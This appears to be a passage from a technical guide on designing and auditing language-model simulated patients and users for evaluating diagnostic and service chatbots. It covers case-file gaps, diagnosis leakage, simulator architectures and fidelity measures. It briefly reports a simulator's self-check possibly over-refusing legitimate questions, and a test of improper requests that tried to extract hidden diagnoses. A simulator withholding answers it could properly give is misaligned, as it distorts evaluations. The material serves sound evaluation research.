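Deciding what the person knows takes more judgement, because patients often know some medical facts about themselves. In *When Should a Virtual Patient Ask?* (2026), the instructions for a nursing simulation let the patient name established diagnoses, medicines and allergies when the nurse asks. The patient can use other professional terms only if there is evidence that someone explained them and that the patient remembers. In customer service, a buyer may know that a parcel is late but not that the warehouse sent it to an old address.

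A case should also keep the person's manner of speaking separate from the facts. *Doctorina MedBench* (2026) stores communication style apart from the clinical record, so an evaluator can make the same patient talkative or curt without changing the right answer.

### When the file has no answer

No file covers every reasonable question. Suppose the headache file doesn't mention jaw pain, and the tested system asks about it. The simulator could say "no", say "I don't know", or make something up.

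These replies lead to different conclusions. Suppose, for illustration, that the system puts the probability of arteritis at 20%, and that jaw pain occurs in 50% of patients with arteritis and 5% of other patients with this kind of headache. Bayes' rule then gives the probability of arteritis after each reply.

| Reply about jaw pain | Probability of arteritis afterwards |
|---|---|
| "No" | 12% |
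| "I don't know" | 20% |
| An invented "yes" | 71% |

False denials also add up. If the system asks two more questions of the same strength and the file lacks those answers too, the three "no" answers together bring the probability below 4%. A system that asks more questions runs into more gaps, so this rule can penalize thoroughness.

Published simulators follow different rules when the case does not contain the information asked for. The prompt in *ProbMedTOD* (2026) requires the patient to deny any symptom that the profile does not mention. The simulator in *Think Like a Doctor* (2026) replies that the information is uncertain or unknown, and the one built by Long and colleagues also expresses uncertainty when no fact in the file matches the question.

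Answering "no" about a symptom missing from the file is reasonable if its absence means that the patient does not have it, as it does by design in DDXPlus. But a hospital record may omit a symptom because the doctor did not ask about it, or asked and did not write down the answer. Answering "I don't know" avoids false evidence but can sound odd, because people usually know whether their jaw hurts.

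A gap in the patient's file can also distort scores for follow-up questions. In AIPatient Arena, all 12 models lost points for not pursuing uncertain answers, with failure rates of about 90% to 99%. But if a patient is uncertain only because the file has a gap, pursuing the answer would yield no more information.

The file should therefore distinguish symptoms the patient has, symptoms the patient denies, and symptoms the source does not mention. MTDiag's format has a marker for this. Before the test, a clinician can list the questions a careful doctor would ask and fill the important gaps in the file, so that every system is tested on the same patient. These additions need their own label, and someone else should check them, since a clinician who knows the diagnosis may make the patient too typical. For the remaining gaps, the simulator can answer "I don't know", and the evaluator can count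 how often it does. Rerunning a sample with "no" as the answer instead shows whether this rule affects the result.

Cases also need a rule for when the tested system requests a test that has no recorded result. Ravenda and colleagues tell the system that the test is unavailable. This adds no false findings, but it may give the system a hint, because results are available only for tests that the original doctors thought worth ordering.

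### How the diagnosis leaks into the case

Other benchmarks let a model invent the missing results, often with the whole record in view, including the final diagnosis. Zhu, Li and Mao (2026), in *Where Does Hindsight Enter Clinical Agent Benchmarks?*, used 27,489 emergency admissions from MIMIC-IV to study whether this gives the answer away. They separated three routes by which knowledge of the diagnosis can enter a benchmark:

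- The evaluator tells the simulator the diagnosis.
- The simulator works from a history that doctors wrote after they knew the diagnosis.
- The tested system reads case text that comes from such a history.

The simulators in this study generate laboratory results and do not play patients, so the study cannot show what a simulated patient would reveal in conversation.

For the first two routes, Zhu and colleagues trained classifiers to predict the diagnosis from real laboratory results and applied them to simulated results for 460 cases. If telling the simulator the diagnosis had added clues to the results, the classifiers would have identified the diagnosis more easily. Across five simulators, telling them the diagnosis changed the diagnostic signal by at most 1.4 percentage points. Working from the later history had a small but consistent effect.

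The simulated results were in fact less informative than the real ones. Zhu and colleagues measured the share of the real signal that survived as

$$\text{retention}=\frac{\bar p_{\text{sim}}-c}{\bar p_{\text{real}}-c}$$

where *p̄* is the average probability that a classifier gives to the true diagnosis, from simulated or real results, and *c* is the probability by chance, 1 in 50. General models that the researchers had simply prompted to supply results retained 16% to 62%, depending on the model and classifier. Models trained on hospital data retained 70% to 84%.

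Simulated test results can still raise scores. In 175 cases of conditions usually diagnosed with laboratory tests, one tested model's top five diagnoses included the right one more often with simulated results than with real ones, by 8 percentage points. The simulator may have made these patients more typical of their disease. When a patient's real result was normal but most patients with the disease have an abnormal one, the simulator produced the abnormal result 61% of the time, compared with 39% when it knew only the patient's sex and main complaint. Zhu and colleagues chose the 175 cases after their main test, so the finding is tentative.

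Case text had a much larger effect. The researchers prepared several versions of the same 1,053 cases. One used the triage record and earlier medical history to reconstruct what the hospital knew when the patient arrived. Another was a summary like those used in benchmarks. A model wrote it from the later record and was told to include only what was known before arrival. A filter removed summaries that stated the diagnosis. Four models then chose among 50 diagnosis groups without asking anything, while six interactive agents could first order up to eight examinations with real results.

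| Text the models read | Four models, no questions | Six agents, with examinations |
|---|---|---|
| Sex and main complaint | 25.2% | – |
| Reconstruction of what was known at arrival | 25.4% | 30.7% |
| Benchmark-style summary | 39.7% | 37.9% |
| History from the discharge summary | 45.3% | 43.2% |

Deleting diagnosis names from every version lowered the scores but left the gaps between versions as large as before. Rewriting the reconstruction as a narrative closed little of the gap, so the style of the text was not the main cause. Zhu and colleagues had not planned this comparison, but they set a rule in advance for repeating it on 1,091 other patients, where the gaps were 11 and 18 points, similar to the original 14 and 20.

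Only two neighbouring agents swapped places in the ranking between the reconstruction and the summary. Hindsight in the text therefore threatens a claim that a system diagnoses 40% of patients more than it threatens a claim that one system is better than another. The researchers used only open models that they could run on their own server, so the size of the effect for leading commercial models is unknown.

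Zhu and colleagues illustrate the problem with an invented patient. In the triage record, a 68-year-old woman feels weak and has a fast pulse. The later summary adds daily ibuprofen use and two days of black, tarry stools, which together point to bleeding in the gut without naming it. A doctor might have learned both facts by asking her on arrival, or the person who wrote the summary might have picked them out because the bleeding was already known. MIMIC-IV has no doctors' notes from the time of arrival to show which happened. The gap therefore mixes hindsight with history that a doctor could properly have taken, so Zhu and colleagues call it an upper bound on the effect of hindsight.

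In a test with a simulated patient, the system would learn about the stools only by asking. Hindsight could still inflate the result. If the writer kept the details that point to the diagnosis and dropped the misleading ones, good questions would get useful replies more often than they do in a clinic. MTDiag's cases of admitted patients and AIPatient Arena both rely on discharge summaries. Chouayfati and colleagues mask the later sections of the record, and they consider one set of abdominal cases free of leakage partly because its compilers excluded histories that name the disease. The audit gives reason to doubt that this is enough, although Zhu and colleagues tested neither collection.

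### Checks to run on a case

Someone should first trace the facts in the finished file back to the source. Zhan and colleagues used an automatic check for missing sections and unsupported statements. A person should still read a sample, because an automatic check can miss a subtle misreading of the source.

Next, two clinicians who have not seen the reference answer should diagnose the patient from the whole file. If they agree on a different answer, the reference may be wrong. If they disagree with each other, the evaluator can accept more than one answer, add the fact that would settle the diagnosis, or drop the case.

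*EarlyDx* (2026) checks for memorized text by giving models the first half of hospital radiology reports and asking them to continue. It compares each continuation with the real second half and with an unrelated report, because radiology reports share many stock phrases. The test could not show whether the commercial models had seen the reports before. Finding no memorized text proves little, so a useful further test is to change details of a case so that the right answer also changes.

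If the file comes from a later record, Zhu and colleagues recommend reporting a baseline that uses only information from the time of arrival. An evaluator who removes diagnosis names to look for other clues should delete them rather than replace them with placeholders. When Zhu and colleagues used placeholders, a classifier's accuracy rose from 49.1% to 52.5%, probably because the number and position of the placeholders were clues.

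The opening message needs its own check for facts that the system should have to ask for. The evaluator can have several models answer from it without asking questions, and then from a version with only the person's age, sex and main complaint. If the models get many more answers right with the full message, it probably contains such a fact, and the evaluator can move that fact to the hidden part of the file.

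A model may also be right only because it names the most common cause. Case writers can test for this with pairs of cases that have the same opening message but different diagnoses. For example, two patients might both start by reporting three weeks of pain, when one has arteritis and the other a tension headache. A model that gives both the same diagnosis can get only one right.

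## Building the simulator

Once the case file is ready, the simulator has to turn it into conversation. The tested system can ask anything, in any words and any order. Each reply should be what the simulated person would say to that question and add nothing the file doesn't support.

### One turn, step by step

Suppose the headache patient with giant cell arteritis had a blood test yesterday and hasn't heard the result. The tested system asks whether her scalp hurts when she touches it and what the blood test showed.

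A model given the whole file and a one-line instruction to play the patient might reply: "Yes, my scalp is very tender, mostly on the left. My jaw hurts when I chew and my vision has changed too. The test showed high inflammation." This reply contains three kinds of error. Mentioning the jaw pain and vision changes is over-disclosure, because the question didn't ask about them. "Mostly on the left" is a fabrication. The test result is in the file, but the patient doesn't know it.

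A controlled simulator handles the same question in five steps.

| Step | What happens with this question |
|---|---|
| Read the question | It has two parts, one about the scalp and one about the blood test |
| Find the facts it asks for | Tender scalp; blood test taken yesterday, with its result |
| Decide what this person would know and say | She can feel her scalp and has no reason to hide it; she doesn't know the result |
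| Phrase the reply | "Yeah, it's sore, mostly on the left. They took blood yesterday but nobody's told me anything." |
| Check it against the file | The file doesn't mention a side, so "mostly on the left" comes out |

The first reply gives the tested system three signs of arteritis and a laboratory result in answer to a single question, so the test can no longer show whether the system would have asked about the jaw and the eyes. After the second reply, the system still has to ask about them.

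The third step involves deciding separately what the person knows and what they are willing to reveal. Many people, for example, know how much they drink but won't tell a stranger who asks. If the simulator never withholds anything, the test cannot show whether the system asks tactfully or returns to a question that the person avoided.

### One model and one prompt

The simplest design leaves all five steps to one model with one set of instructions. *AgentClinic* (Schmidgall, Ziaei and colleagues, 2024) uses this design in a simulated clinic with four roles. The tested system plays the doctor. One model plays the patient, another supplies examination and test results, and a third compares the final diagnosis with the correct one. Each role receives only its own part of the case. The patient has the symptoms, history and lifestyle, but does not know the diagnosis (*Adaptive Reasoning and Acting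 in Medical Language Agents*, 2024).

Dividing the case this way doesn't control how much the patient reveals at once, and a model with medical knowledge may still guess the disease from the symptoms and hint at it. Three clinicians rated the realism of AgentClinic's patients at 6.7 out of 10 on average, and said the patients talked too much and needlessly repeated the doctor's questions.

The choice of model for the patient may also have affected the results. With GPT-4 as the doctor, diagnostic accuracy was 52% when GPT-4 played the patient, 48% with GPT-3.5 and 46% with Mixtral. Schmidgall and colleagues think GPT-4 probably gave more detailed replies. If so, part of the doctor's score came from the extra detail in those replies rather than from good questions. But the 52% has a margin of error of 3.3 points, so chance could explain much of the difference.

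A single prompt also doesn't reliably give a simulated patient an attitude. Schmidgall and colleagues added instructions to act out a prejudice, such as distrusting a doctor because of their sexual orientation. In the gender bias tests, GPT-4 openly refused the instruction 25 times in 215 dialogues.

### Sorting the question before answering

In a second design, the simulator identifies the type of question before replying and then follows the rule for that type. *Automatic Interactive Evaluation for Large Language Models with State Aware Patient Simulator* (2024) uses this design for its state-aware patient simulator. The simulator should answer an effective question completely and add nothing more. If the question is ineffective, such as a vague request for more information, the simulator should reveal nothing about the patient.

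The rule stops a system from getting every fact in the case file by repeating "tell me more". But doctors also ask good open questions, such as "What else has been bothering you?" If the simulator classes this question as ineffective, it reveals nothing in reply to a reasonable question, and if it treats the question as a request for every symptom, it reveals them all at once. A case writer can avoid both problems by marking which facts the patient would volunteer and in what order. The simulator then releases one or two of them for each open question.

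In *MedRoundsQA* (2026), the simulator's reply depends on what the patient's record contains. The simulator gives the answer if the record has it, says it doesn't know if the question is unanswerable, and says no if the question is about a symptom that the record doesn't mention. The last rule risks false denials whenever the record is incomplete.

MedRoundsQA compared three models in the patient's role and chose DeepSeek-Chat, which followed the rules best or nearly best with each of three doctor models. When only the patient model was changed, with GPT-4o as the doctor on 100 cases, diagnostic accuracy varied by no more than two percentage points, compared with six in AgentClinic. Strict rules may reduce how much a patient model's own habits affect the score, but the two tests used different cases and models, and 100 cases are too few to rule out a moderate effect from the patient model.

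### Looking up the answer in a structured record

In both designs so far, the model that writes the reply can see the patient's history. *Simulated patient systems powered by large language model-based AI agents* (Yu, Zhou and colleagues, 2025) describes a simulator, AIPatient, in which the component that writes the reply does not have the record. AIPatient stores 1,500 hospital admissions as a network of linked facts, the same kind of structure that AIPatient Arena uses. Six components, each a language model with its own task, share the work of each reply.

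Yu and colleagues illustrate this with the question "How long have you experienced soreness in your chest?" One component generalizes it to a question about the duration of a symptom. Another writes a database query, and a third retrieves the linked facts that the patient has soreness in the chest and has had it for six to eight months. A checker tests whether this answers the question, and if it doesn't, the system rewords the question and searches again. A rewriter then puts the answer into the first person, in a style that suits the patient's personality, and a sixth component updates a summary of the conversation.

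The rewriter has no access to the network, so when the search returns only a tender scalp, it cannot reveal jaw pain from the record, though it can still add made-up details.

The researchers tested retrieval with 524 questions about 56 patients. The table shows the share of correct answers.

| Setup | All questions in the set | Medical history | Family and social history |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model without the network or the six components | 68.9% | 53.5% | 13.3% |
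| Network, with only the component that writes queries | 82.6% | 25.8% | 60.0% |
| Complete system | 94.2% | 87.1% | 85.6% |

The middle row shows that a database alone is not enough. On medical history, that setup did worse than a model with no network at all. A lookup fails when the query doesn't match the way the record stores the fact, and the other components are there largely to fix that mismatch. Even in the complete system, rewording the questions significantly changed accuracy on medical history, though not overall. Medical students who tried AIPatient noted that it worked less well with unusual questions.

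These failures matter in an evaluation because they count against the tested system. If the lookup can't match the wording of a good question, the simulator returns "I don't know" and the question looks worthless.

The 94% also covers only part of what a simulator has to do. The researchers wrote the questions from the records, so every question had an answer, and the simulator was never tested on gaps in the record. They also scored the facts as the search returned them, before the rewriter turned them into speech. In a separate test with 32 personalities, the rewriting lost a median of 2% of the information and at most 5.9%. AIPatient's checker runs before the rewriter, so it cannot catch anything the rewriter drops or adds.

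### Separate layers and a check on the reply

*ClinVerse* (Chen, Chen and colleagues, 2026) checks each simulated patient's reply just before sending it. It is a simulated hospital with cases built from about 150,000 real records, and it represents each patient in two layers. The outer layer talks to the tested system and holds only what a patient could report, such as symptoms, past illnesses and personality. The inner layer holds the whole case, including the diagnosis and test results, and passes results only to a simulated laboratory. A self-check compares each reply with what the patient may know and with the case, and it revises or rejects replies that are unsupported, reveal restricted facts, or reveal a permitted fact too early.

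To test this design, Chen and colleagues made six improper requests in each of 100 cases, asking for the diagnosis, examination results and the complete medical record. They sent the same 600 requests to four versions of the patient, with and without each safeguard.

| Version of the patient | Any disclosure | Disclosure on requests about tests | Refusal |
|---|---|---|---|
| One layer, no self-check | 47.2% | 87.0% | 10.0% |
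| Two layers, no self-check | 36.8% | 66.0% | 19.7% |
| One layer, self-check | 25.5% | 67.0% | 62.8% |
| Two layers, self-check | 5.7% | 13.5% | 84.7% |

The first column of figures is the share of all replies that appeared to reveal something restricted, either the diagnosis or an objective finding that the patient's information didn't support. The second covers only requests about tests and counts the replies that revealed examination results. The third counts replies in which the simulated patient refused or said the information was unavailable. A program assigned these labels by searching for particular words, so they are approximate, and no clinician judged the replies.

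Neither safeguard was enough by itself. With two layers but no self-check, the simulator still gave apparent test results in 66% of its replies to requests about tests, although the outer layer had no results to reveal. Many of these results were therefore probably made up. Withholding a fact from a model doesn't stop it from inventing one, so the design also needs a check on the finished reply.

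A simulator could also reach a low disclosure rate by refusing everything, so the 84.7% refusal rate should be compared with how often the simulator refuses ordinary questions. Chen and colleagues examined 98 conversations in which the model Qwen3-32B asked the simulated patient a total of 393 questions. Few replies contained refusal wording, and in most of those the patient was unsure about a symptom, an earlier illness or a medicine. Only two were replies to explicit requests for results that the patient couldn't have, and in both the simulator correctly referred the doctor to the laboratory.

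So the self-check rarely produced an open refusal in normal use. It may still have suppressed legitimate answers in less obvious ways. The simulator should reply "I'm not sure" only when the file has no answer, and a search for refusal words can't show whether that was the case. Qwen3-32B obtained only 14% of the hidden information, weighted by importance, and the best model tested, GPT-5.6 Luna, obtained 36%. Weak questioning may explain most of the shortfall, but an overcautious simulated patient would also lower the figures. An evaluator can test for overcaution by asking one direct question about every hidden fact in a sample of files and counting how many facts the simulator reveals.

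Unusually, ClinVerse also predicts results for tests that the hospital never ran, using a model trained on laboratory records. When Chen and colleagues returned an empty result instead, the tested system identified the broad disease group in 39.2% of cases, compared with 35.6% when it received predictions. They suggest that the missing results may have acted as a clue. The predictions may also have misled the system, because the prediction model recognized only 77% of abnormal results in its own evaluation.

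### Giving the patient a manner

All of these controls concern facts. Two people with the same illness and the same knowledge can still be very different to interview.

Kyung, Chung and colleagues (2025), in *PatientSim*, vary four things in patients who come to an emergency department:

- Personality is impatient, overanxious, distrustful, overly positive, verbose or neutral.
- Language proficiency is basic, intermediate or advanced.
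- Recall of medical history is high or low.
- Mental state is normal or highly confused.

Combining the first three gives 36 kinds of patient (6 × 3 × 2). The 37th is the highly confused patient, who always has a neutral personality, intermediate language and good recall. Confusion can look like poor language or poor memory, so if a patient had all three, the evaluator couldn't tell which one had caused a problem.

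Kyung and colleagues built 170 patient profiles from hospital records and limited them to five illnesses that a doctor could reasonably tell apart by talking to the patient, such as pneumonia and stroke. Four clinicians then held 108 conversations with the simulator and rated its quality at an average of 3.89 out of 4. The clinicians knew in advance which traits each patient was supposed to have, so the score reflects how well the patient matched a description, not whether the clinicians would have recognized the traits unprompted.

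Some of these traits change only the wording of an answer, while others change which facts the tested system can obtain. A patient with basic English can still report jaw pain in simple words, but one with poor recall may never name a medicine, however well the system asks. The evaluator should record which facts the system cannot obtain from such a patient and exclude those facts from the full-information condition.

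*PersonaChatBench* (2026) states this boundary. Its five health personas change how the user tells the case but not which clinical facts are true. A user who knows medicine may use medical terms more comfortably but has no additional test results. The personas also include two pairs whose members differ only in how much the user trusts the system at the start, so trust is a likely reason for any difference in results within a pair.

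A persona can also interfere with a test of how well a chatbot asks questions. *SIM-UT* (2026), which tests medical triage chatbots over WhatsApp, has simulated users mention their symptoms gradually over as many as ten turns and play down or dispute the risk the chatbot identifies. This is a good test of whether a chatbot keeps to sound advice under pressure. But if the symptoms come out regardless of the questions, a chatbot that never asks will still receive many of them.

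### A simulator built from real patient conversations

Most designers choose traits from the literature or from experts' advice. In *The complexities of patient-centred conversational artificial intelligence*, Matos, Buege and colleagues (2026) instead began with 2,053 real conversations between patients and a chatbot, and found that people varied widely in how they communicated and expressed emotion. Their simulator models the clinical content separately from the patient's emotional state, conversational strategy and writing style, and an evaluator can vary each of these last three independently.

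*EmoPatient* (2026), a simulator for palliative care training, makes a similar separation. Its "Emotion Director" sends signals that guide the emotion in each reply, while the patient's profile supplies the clinical facts.

Matos and colleagues asked 15 people to tell simulated conversations from real ones. The judges were right 55% of the time, compared with the 50% expected from guessing if half the conversations were real. This is strong evidence that the text looks real, but weaker evidence that the simulated patients reveal the right things, because the judges could not see what a patient left out.

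The researchers then used five personas to test how well four language models judged the urgency of a case, and clinicians graded 1,164 cases. The researchers found that communication style can significantly change triage, the decision about how soon a patient needs care. They warn that systems designed for idealized patients may serve real ones badly and widen existing health disparities.

A terse patient may produce a different result from other personas because it revealed fewer facts, or because it revealed the same facts in words that sounded less alarming. Running the clean-list condition for each persona can separate these causes. If the difference disappears, the wording or the course of the conversation caused it. If it remains, the tested system failed to obtain some of the facts from one of the personas.

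### Why assistant models make unnatural users

Most simulators run on models trained to be helpful assistants, and this training affects their replies. Jiang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Multi-Stage Patient Role-Playing Framework for Realistic Clinical Interactions*, gave models real doctors' questions from a Chinese gastroenterology clinic, along with each patient's record and traits, and compared the models' replies with what the patients had said. Across the models, the replies were polite, well organized and medically coherent, but lacked real patients' emotional ups and downs and personal habits of speech.

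The Ch-PatientSim dataset starts from 150 real patients. A language model generated more cases by giving existing ones different traits, and people checked the results, bringing the total to 591. About three-quarters of the cases are partly artificial, so a model whose replies differ from the reference replies in those cases may still reply as real patients would.

The results also show that an AI judge can easily overlook stiff language. The judge gave DeepSeek-V3 the highest naturalness score of the seven unmodified models, 3.96 out of 5, yet its replies were the least similar to the reference replies on most measures. Length may explain part of this, since long replies share fewer phrases with short reference replies. But long, well-formed replies are also one of the signs that a patient is simulated.

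*Flipping the Dialogue* (Naous, Laban and colleagues, 2025) traces the problem to how developers train assistants, which is to give complete, well-structured answers and go along with the other party. Real users type as little as they can, reveal what they want over several messages, and end the conversation when they have had enough.

In one of their tests, a simulated user asked a multiple-choice question, and the assistant replied that it wasn't sure and asked the user for the answer. A person who needed the answer couldn't supply it, but GPT-4o, instructed to play the user, stayed in the role only 39% of the time and otherwise tried to answer its own question. GPT-4o-mini stayed in the role 80% of the time. In a medical test, the same error would produce a simulated patient who suggests a diagnosis when the doctor seems stuck.

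Naous and colleagues therefore trained models to be users from the start. Using 343,951 conversations between people and ChatGPT, they trained the models to predict the user's next message instead of the assistant's. Each conversation supplied one training example for every user message and one more for the point where the user left. That last example taught the models to produce a marker that ends the conversation, which assistants in the user's role rarely did at the right time.

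The trained model, UserLM, also needs a description of its user's goal. Without one, an evaluator cannot steer it towards a particular task, but if the description includes every detail, UserLM mostly repeats it. The researchers therefore had GPT-4o summarize each real conversation as a general aim without specifics, and trained UserLM to produce messages that fit the aim. Training worked better when it started from a base model, which has learned to predict text but has not yet been trained as an assistant. The larger version of UserLM, with eight billion parameters, stayed in the user's role 94% of the time in the multiple-choice test.

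The researchers go further and conclude that better assistants make worse simulators, but the evidence for this is mixed. GPT-4o was worse than GPT-4o-mini at staying in its role and keeping to its aim, but its opening messages were more varied. The comparison also predates current models, so an evaluator should repeat the role test with whatever model will play the patient.

### The trade-off between natural speech and the case file

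UserLM was designed to invent details, which is realistic in general conversation but risky in a test with a fixed case file. In tests by Naous and colleagues, GPT-4o scored 57.4% on 65 programming and mathematics tasks when UserLM played the user, and 74.6% when GPT-4o played the user as well. They attribute the lower score to more realistic conversation. However, UserLM added demands that were not in the original task at a rate of 43.8%, compared with 1.1% for GPT-4o as the user. Some were harmless, such as a name for a function, but others made the task harder, such as a ban on two built-in commands. These added demands may therefore explain part of the 17-point difference. The equivalent in medicine would be a simulated patient who adds a symptom that is not in the case file.

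Prompted models have the same trade-off. In *LLM-empowered Chatbots for Psychiatrist and Patient Simulation* (2023), doctors compared two versions of a simulated psychiatric patient, one of which was instructed to speak colloquially and resist some questions. They found that version more realistic, with an average score of 2.21 against 1.93, but it also tended to report more symptoms that weren't in the patient's file. The researchers suspect that the instructions about style and resistance made the model follow the listed symptoms less closely.

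One remedy is to handle facts and style one after the other. Jiang and colleagues settle the clinical content first, then add personality and emotion, and finally adjust the fluency and detail to what the patient can remember, understand and express. With the small model Qwen2.5-7B, this raised the AI judge's score for factual consistency from 3.80 to 3.92 out of 5 and its score for consistency with the patient's traits from 3.75 to 3.91. Two other orders of the same stages gave smaller gains. One began with the facts and the other ended with them, but the first did not score higher on factual consistency, so these results do not show that the gains come from starting with the facts.

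Whatever the order, the last step should be a check on the exact words that the tested system will receive. The check should treat "my head's killing me" as a way of reporting a bad headache, but "it started after I fell" as a new fact. If the check is too strict, every patient's replies will go back to being polite summaries of the record, and if it is too loose, the liveliest patients will also be the least accurate. The evaluator can measure accuracy by keeping the plain and styled versions of each reply and having a person compare a sample for facts that the styling added or lost.

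How natural the simulator's replies should be depends on the purpose of the test. An evaluator comparing which questions two systems ask can use plain replies with tightly controlled facts, since looser replies add noise to the comparison. An evaluator testing whether a system can cope with vague, frightened or impatient people needs a simulator that sounds like them. A customer service test might use plain replies to check whether the system asks for the order number, and then have the same customer write "its still not here??" to see whether the system works out what to ask.

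## Checking how faithful the simulator is

A simulator with all these controls can still misrepresent the people it stands for. *Fidelity* is how closely it matches them, and it involves three separate questions: whether the simulator keeps to the facts in the case file, whether it behaves like people, and whether it rates or ranks the tested systems as people do.

A simulator can pass one of these checks and fail another. One that recites the file in complete sentences makes no factual errors, but few patients talk that way. UserLM, the model trained on real users' messages, writes more like a user but often adds demands that aren't in the task. Either simulator could still rank two tested systems correctly if its faults affect both equally. A simulator with accurate facts and natural replies could rank them incorrectly, for example by answering 30 questions from a system that most people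 would have abandoned after ten.

### Auditing the facts

To check the facts, annotators split a sample of the simulator's replies into separate claims and compare each claim with the case file. They label each claim as supported, contradicted or not mentioned, and note whether the question asked for that information.

Suppose the system being tested asks the headache patient whether her scalp hurts, and the simulator replies, "Yes, it's really sore. My jaw aches when I chew, too. It all started after a cold, but my eyes are fine."

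| Claim | Compared with the file | Did the question ask for it? |
|---|---|---|
| Her scalp is sore | Supported | Yes |
| Her jaw aches when she chews | Supported | No |
| It started after a cold | Absent | No |
| Her eyes are fine | Contradicted: the file records changes in vision | No |

The jaw pain is an over-disclosure, and the last two claims are fabrications. Annotators who counted only contradictions would find one error in this reply instead of three. Annotators should also record the opposite of over-disclosure, when the simulator withholds a fact that the patient would have given in answer to the question.

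The sample should cover every persona and every tested system, because different systems ask different questions. It should also include many questions that the file cannot answer, since a simulator is more likely to invent answers to those. A larger sample puts a tighter limit on the error rate. If annotators find no errors in 300 replies, they can be about 95% confident that the true rate is below 1%, but if they check only 50 and find none, they can only rule out rates above about 6%.

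*Think Like a Doctor*, whose simulator plays emergency patients, reports that three annotators checked all 265 replies in 45 conversations and found that 0.75% contradicted the patient's profile. That is about two replies, so the true rate could plausibly be from 0.1% to 2.7%. The figure doesn't count invented details that the profile doesn't mention. The simulated patients are also instructed to be vague about where a symptom is, what it feels like and when it began, and vague replies, such as saying that a belly "feels weird", make few claims that could contradict a profile.

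The annotators' agreement was 0.98 on Gwet's AC1, a statistic that corrects for chance and equals 1 when agreement is perfect. Because errors were so rare, nearly all of this agreement was on replies without errors. If three annotators each flagged two of the 265 replies, and no two flagged the same one, AC1 would still be 0.98. An audit should therefore also report how many of the errors at least two annotators found.

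### Published error rates

Li and Lebai Lutfi (2026), in *Large Language Model–Based Virtual Patient Systems for History-Taking in Medical Education*, reviewed 39 studies of simulated patients and reported hallucination rates of 0.31% to 5%. They defined hallucination as content that is factually incorrect or contextually irrelevant, so a true but off-topic remark counts as one, but it is unclear whether a harmless invented detail does. They did not combine the studies' results statistically because the measures differed too much.

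The lowest figure comes from a version of the model Qwen2.5-72B trained further on medical dialogues. This training reduced its rate from 3.71% to 0.31% in conversations of at most five rounds. Elsewhere, the review attributes the same 0.31% to GPT-4o, so it is worth checking the original study before citing the figure.

Li and Lebai Lutfi recommend a maximum error rate of 5%. If that means 5% of replies, and errors occur independently, 54% of conversations with 15 replies would contain at least one error. At a rate of 0.31%, fewer than 5% of them would. It also matters which fact is wrong, because inventing jaw pain can change the diagnosis, while inventing a cold probably won't. Annotators can mark in advance which facts affect the outcome and report errors about those facts separately.

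### Judging whether a conversation seems real

The easiest way to check a simulator's behaviour is to ask people with relevant experience whether it is realistic. In *Can LLM Agents Resolve Service Failures?* (2026), people with at least two years' experience in service industries rated 200 conversations with simulated customers who had complaints, and gave the simulator an average of 4.12 out of 5 for realism.

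*Think Like a Doctor* used a comparison instead. Three physicians saw 41 conversations, each with two possible versions of the patient's last reply, and chose the one more representative of patients in practice. One reply came from PatientSim, the simulator with 37 kinds of patient, and the other from the vaguer version built on it, but the physicians didn't know which was which. They preferred the vaguer patient in 19 scenarios (46.3%) and the original in 10 (24.4%), and the remaining 12 counted as comparable. If neither version were better, a split at least this uneven would occur about once in seven tests.

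The physicians also disagreed with one another. Any two gave the same verdict in only 29% to 42% of the scenarios, close to the 33% expected if they chose at random among three options. The researchers point out that at least two physicians agreed in 70% of the scenarios, but three people choosing at random would do so 78% of the time.

The researchers attribute the disagreement to specialization. One physician, a gastroenterologist, called 22 scenarios comparable, mostly because they lay outside that field. AC1 was 0.48 in the other 19 scenarios, compared with 0.06 across all 41. But keeping only those 19 removes all of the gastroenterologist's ties, which tends to raise agreement whether or not specialization matters. Agreement between the other two physicians hardly changed, from 41.5% to 42.1%. The study is therefore only weak evidence that the vaguer patient is more realistic.

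Two physicians also read ten complete conversations and noticed faults that a single reply couldn't reveal. Some patients abruptly disclosed a symptom late in the conversation, and some suggested their own diagnosis. The simulator's instructions encourage the second fault by telling fluent patients to name a disease they suspect instead of describing the symptom. An audit that counts contradictions would miss this fault, even though the patient may be giving away the answer.

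People seem to agree more when they only have to judge whether a simulator follows a description. In *Ask or Answer* (2026), which simulates users who hold mistaken beliefs about health, pairs of annotators agreed 83% of the time on how accurately the simulator played its persona. In the customer service study, 99% of the ratings for following the persona were 4 or 5, compared with 85.6% of the ratings for realism. These scores show that the simulators can play their personas, but not how many real users, if any, resemble those personas.

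### Telling real from simulated

In a more demanding test, judges try to tell real conversations from simulated ones. Accuracy far below 50% reveals a difference as well as accuracy far above it, because judges who consistently mislabel the two groups can still separate them. People who judged the simulator built by Matos and colleagues were 55% accurate, which is close to guessing.

Judges usually see one or two conversations at a time, so they cannot notice which kinds of patients are missing from the simulation. Suppose 100 real patients and 100 simulated ones answer a question about when their headaches began.

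| Kind of patient | Typical reply | Real | Simulated |
|---|---|---|---|
| Detailed | "About three weeks ago, and it's worse in the mornings." | 40 | 90 |
| Terse | "3 weeks" | 35 | 8 |
| Confused | "After the holiday? No, that was my back." | 25 | 2 |

Each simulated reply could have come from a real patient, so a judge who reads them one at a time has no reason to reject any. But the simulated group has almost no confused patients and few terse ones. A judge who knew the numbers in the table could be right 75% of the time by calling every detailed patient simulated and every other patient real.

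An evaluator can measure this gap by comparing the shares directly. If *P(c)* is the share of real users in group *c* and *Q(c)* is the share of simulated users, the Kullback–Leibler divergence is

$$\mathrm{KL}(P\,\|\,Q)=\sum_c P(c)\,\ln\frac{P(c)}{Q(c)}$$

The Kullback–Leibler divergence is zero when the shares are identical and grows when the simulator rarely shows behaviour that is common among real users. In the example it is 0.82. Exchanging *P* and *Q* gives 0.56, and this value grows when the simulator often shows behaviour that is rare among real users. The Jensen–Shannon divergence captures both kinds of mismatch in one number by comparing each set of shares with the average of the two.

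### The gap between simulated and real populations

*Measuring and Mitigating the Distributional Gap Between Real and Simulated User Behaviors* (Mehri, Laban and colleagues, 2026) applied this approach to 24 simulators. The researchers took 5,000 real conversations with ChatGPT about coding and 5,000 about writing, and gave each simulator the user's goal from every conversation. A language model then described how the user behaved in each real and simulated conversation, including how they made requests, supplied background and responded to the assistant. Software converted the descriptions into numbers and sorted them into 500 groups of similar behaviour. The researchers then compared the share of real users in each group with the share of simulated users.

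To test the grouping, the researchers showed 15 people sets of three descriptions, two from one group and one from another. The participants picked the odd one out 86.7% of the time. As a baseline, the researchers also compared the real users with other real users who had similar goals.

| Compared with real users | Coding | Writing |
|---|---|---|
| Other real users | 0.028 | 0.020 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 0.246 | 0.466 |
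| GPT-5.4 | 0.248 | 0.479 |
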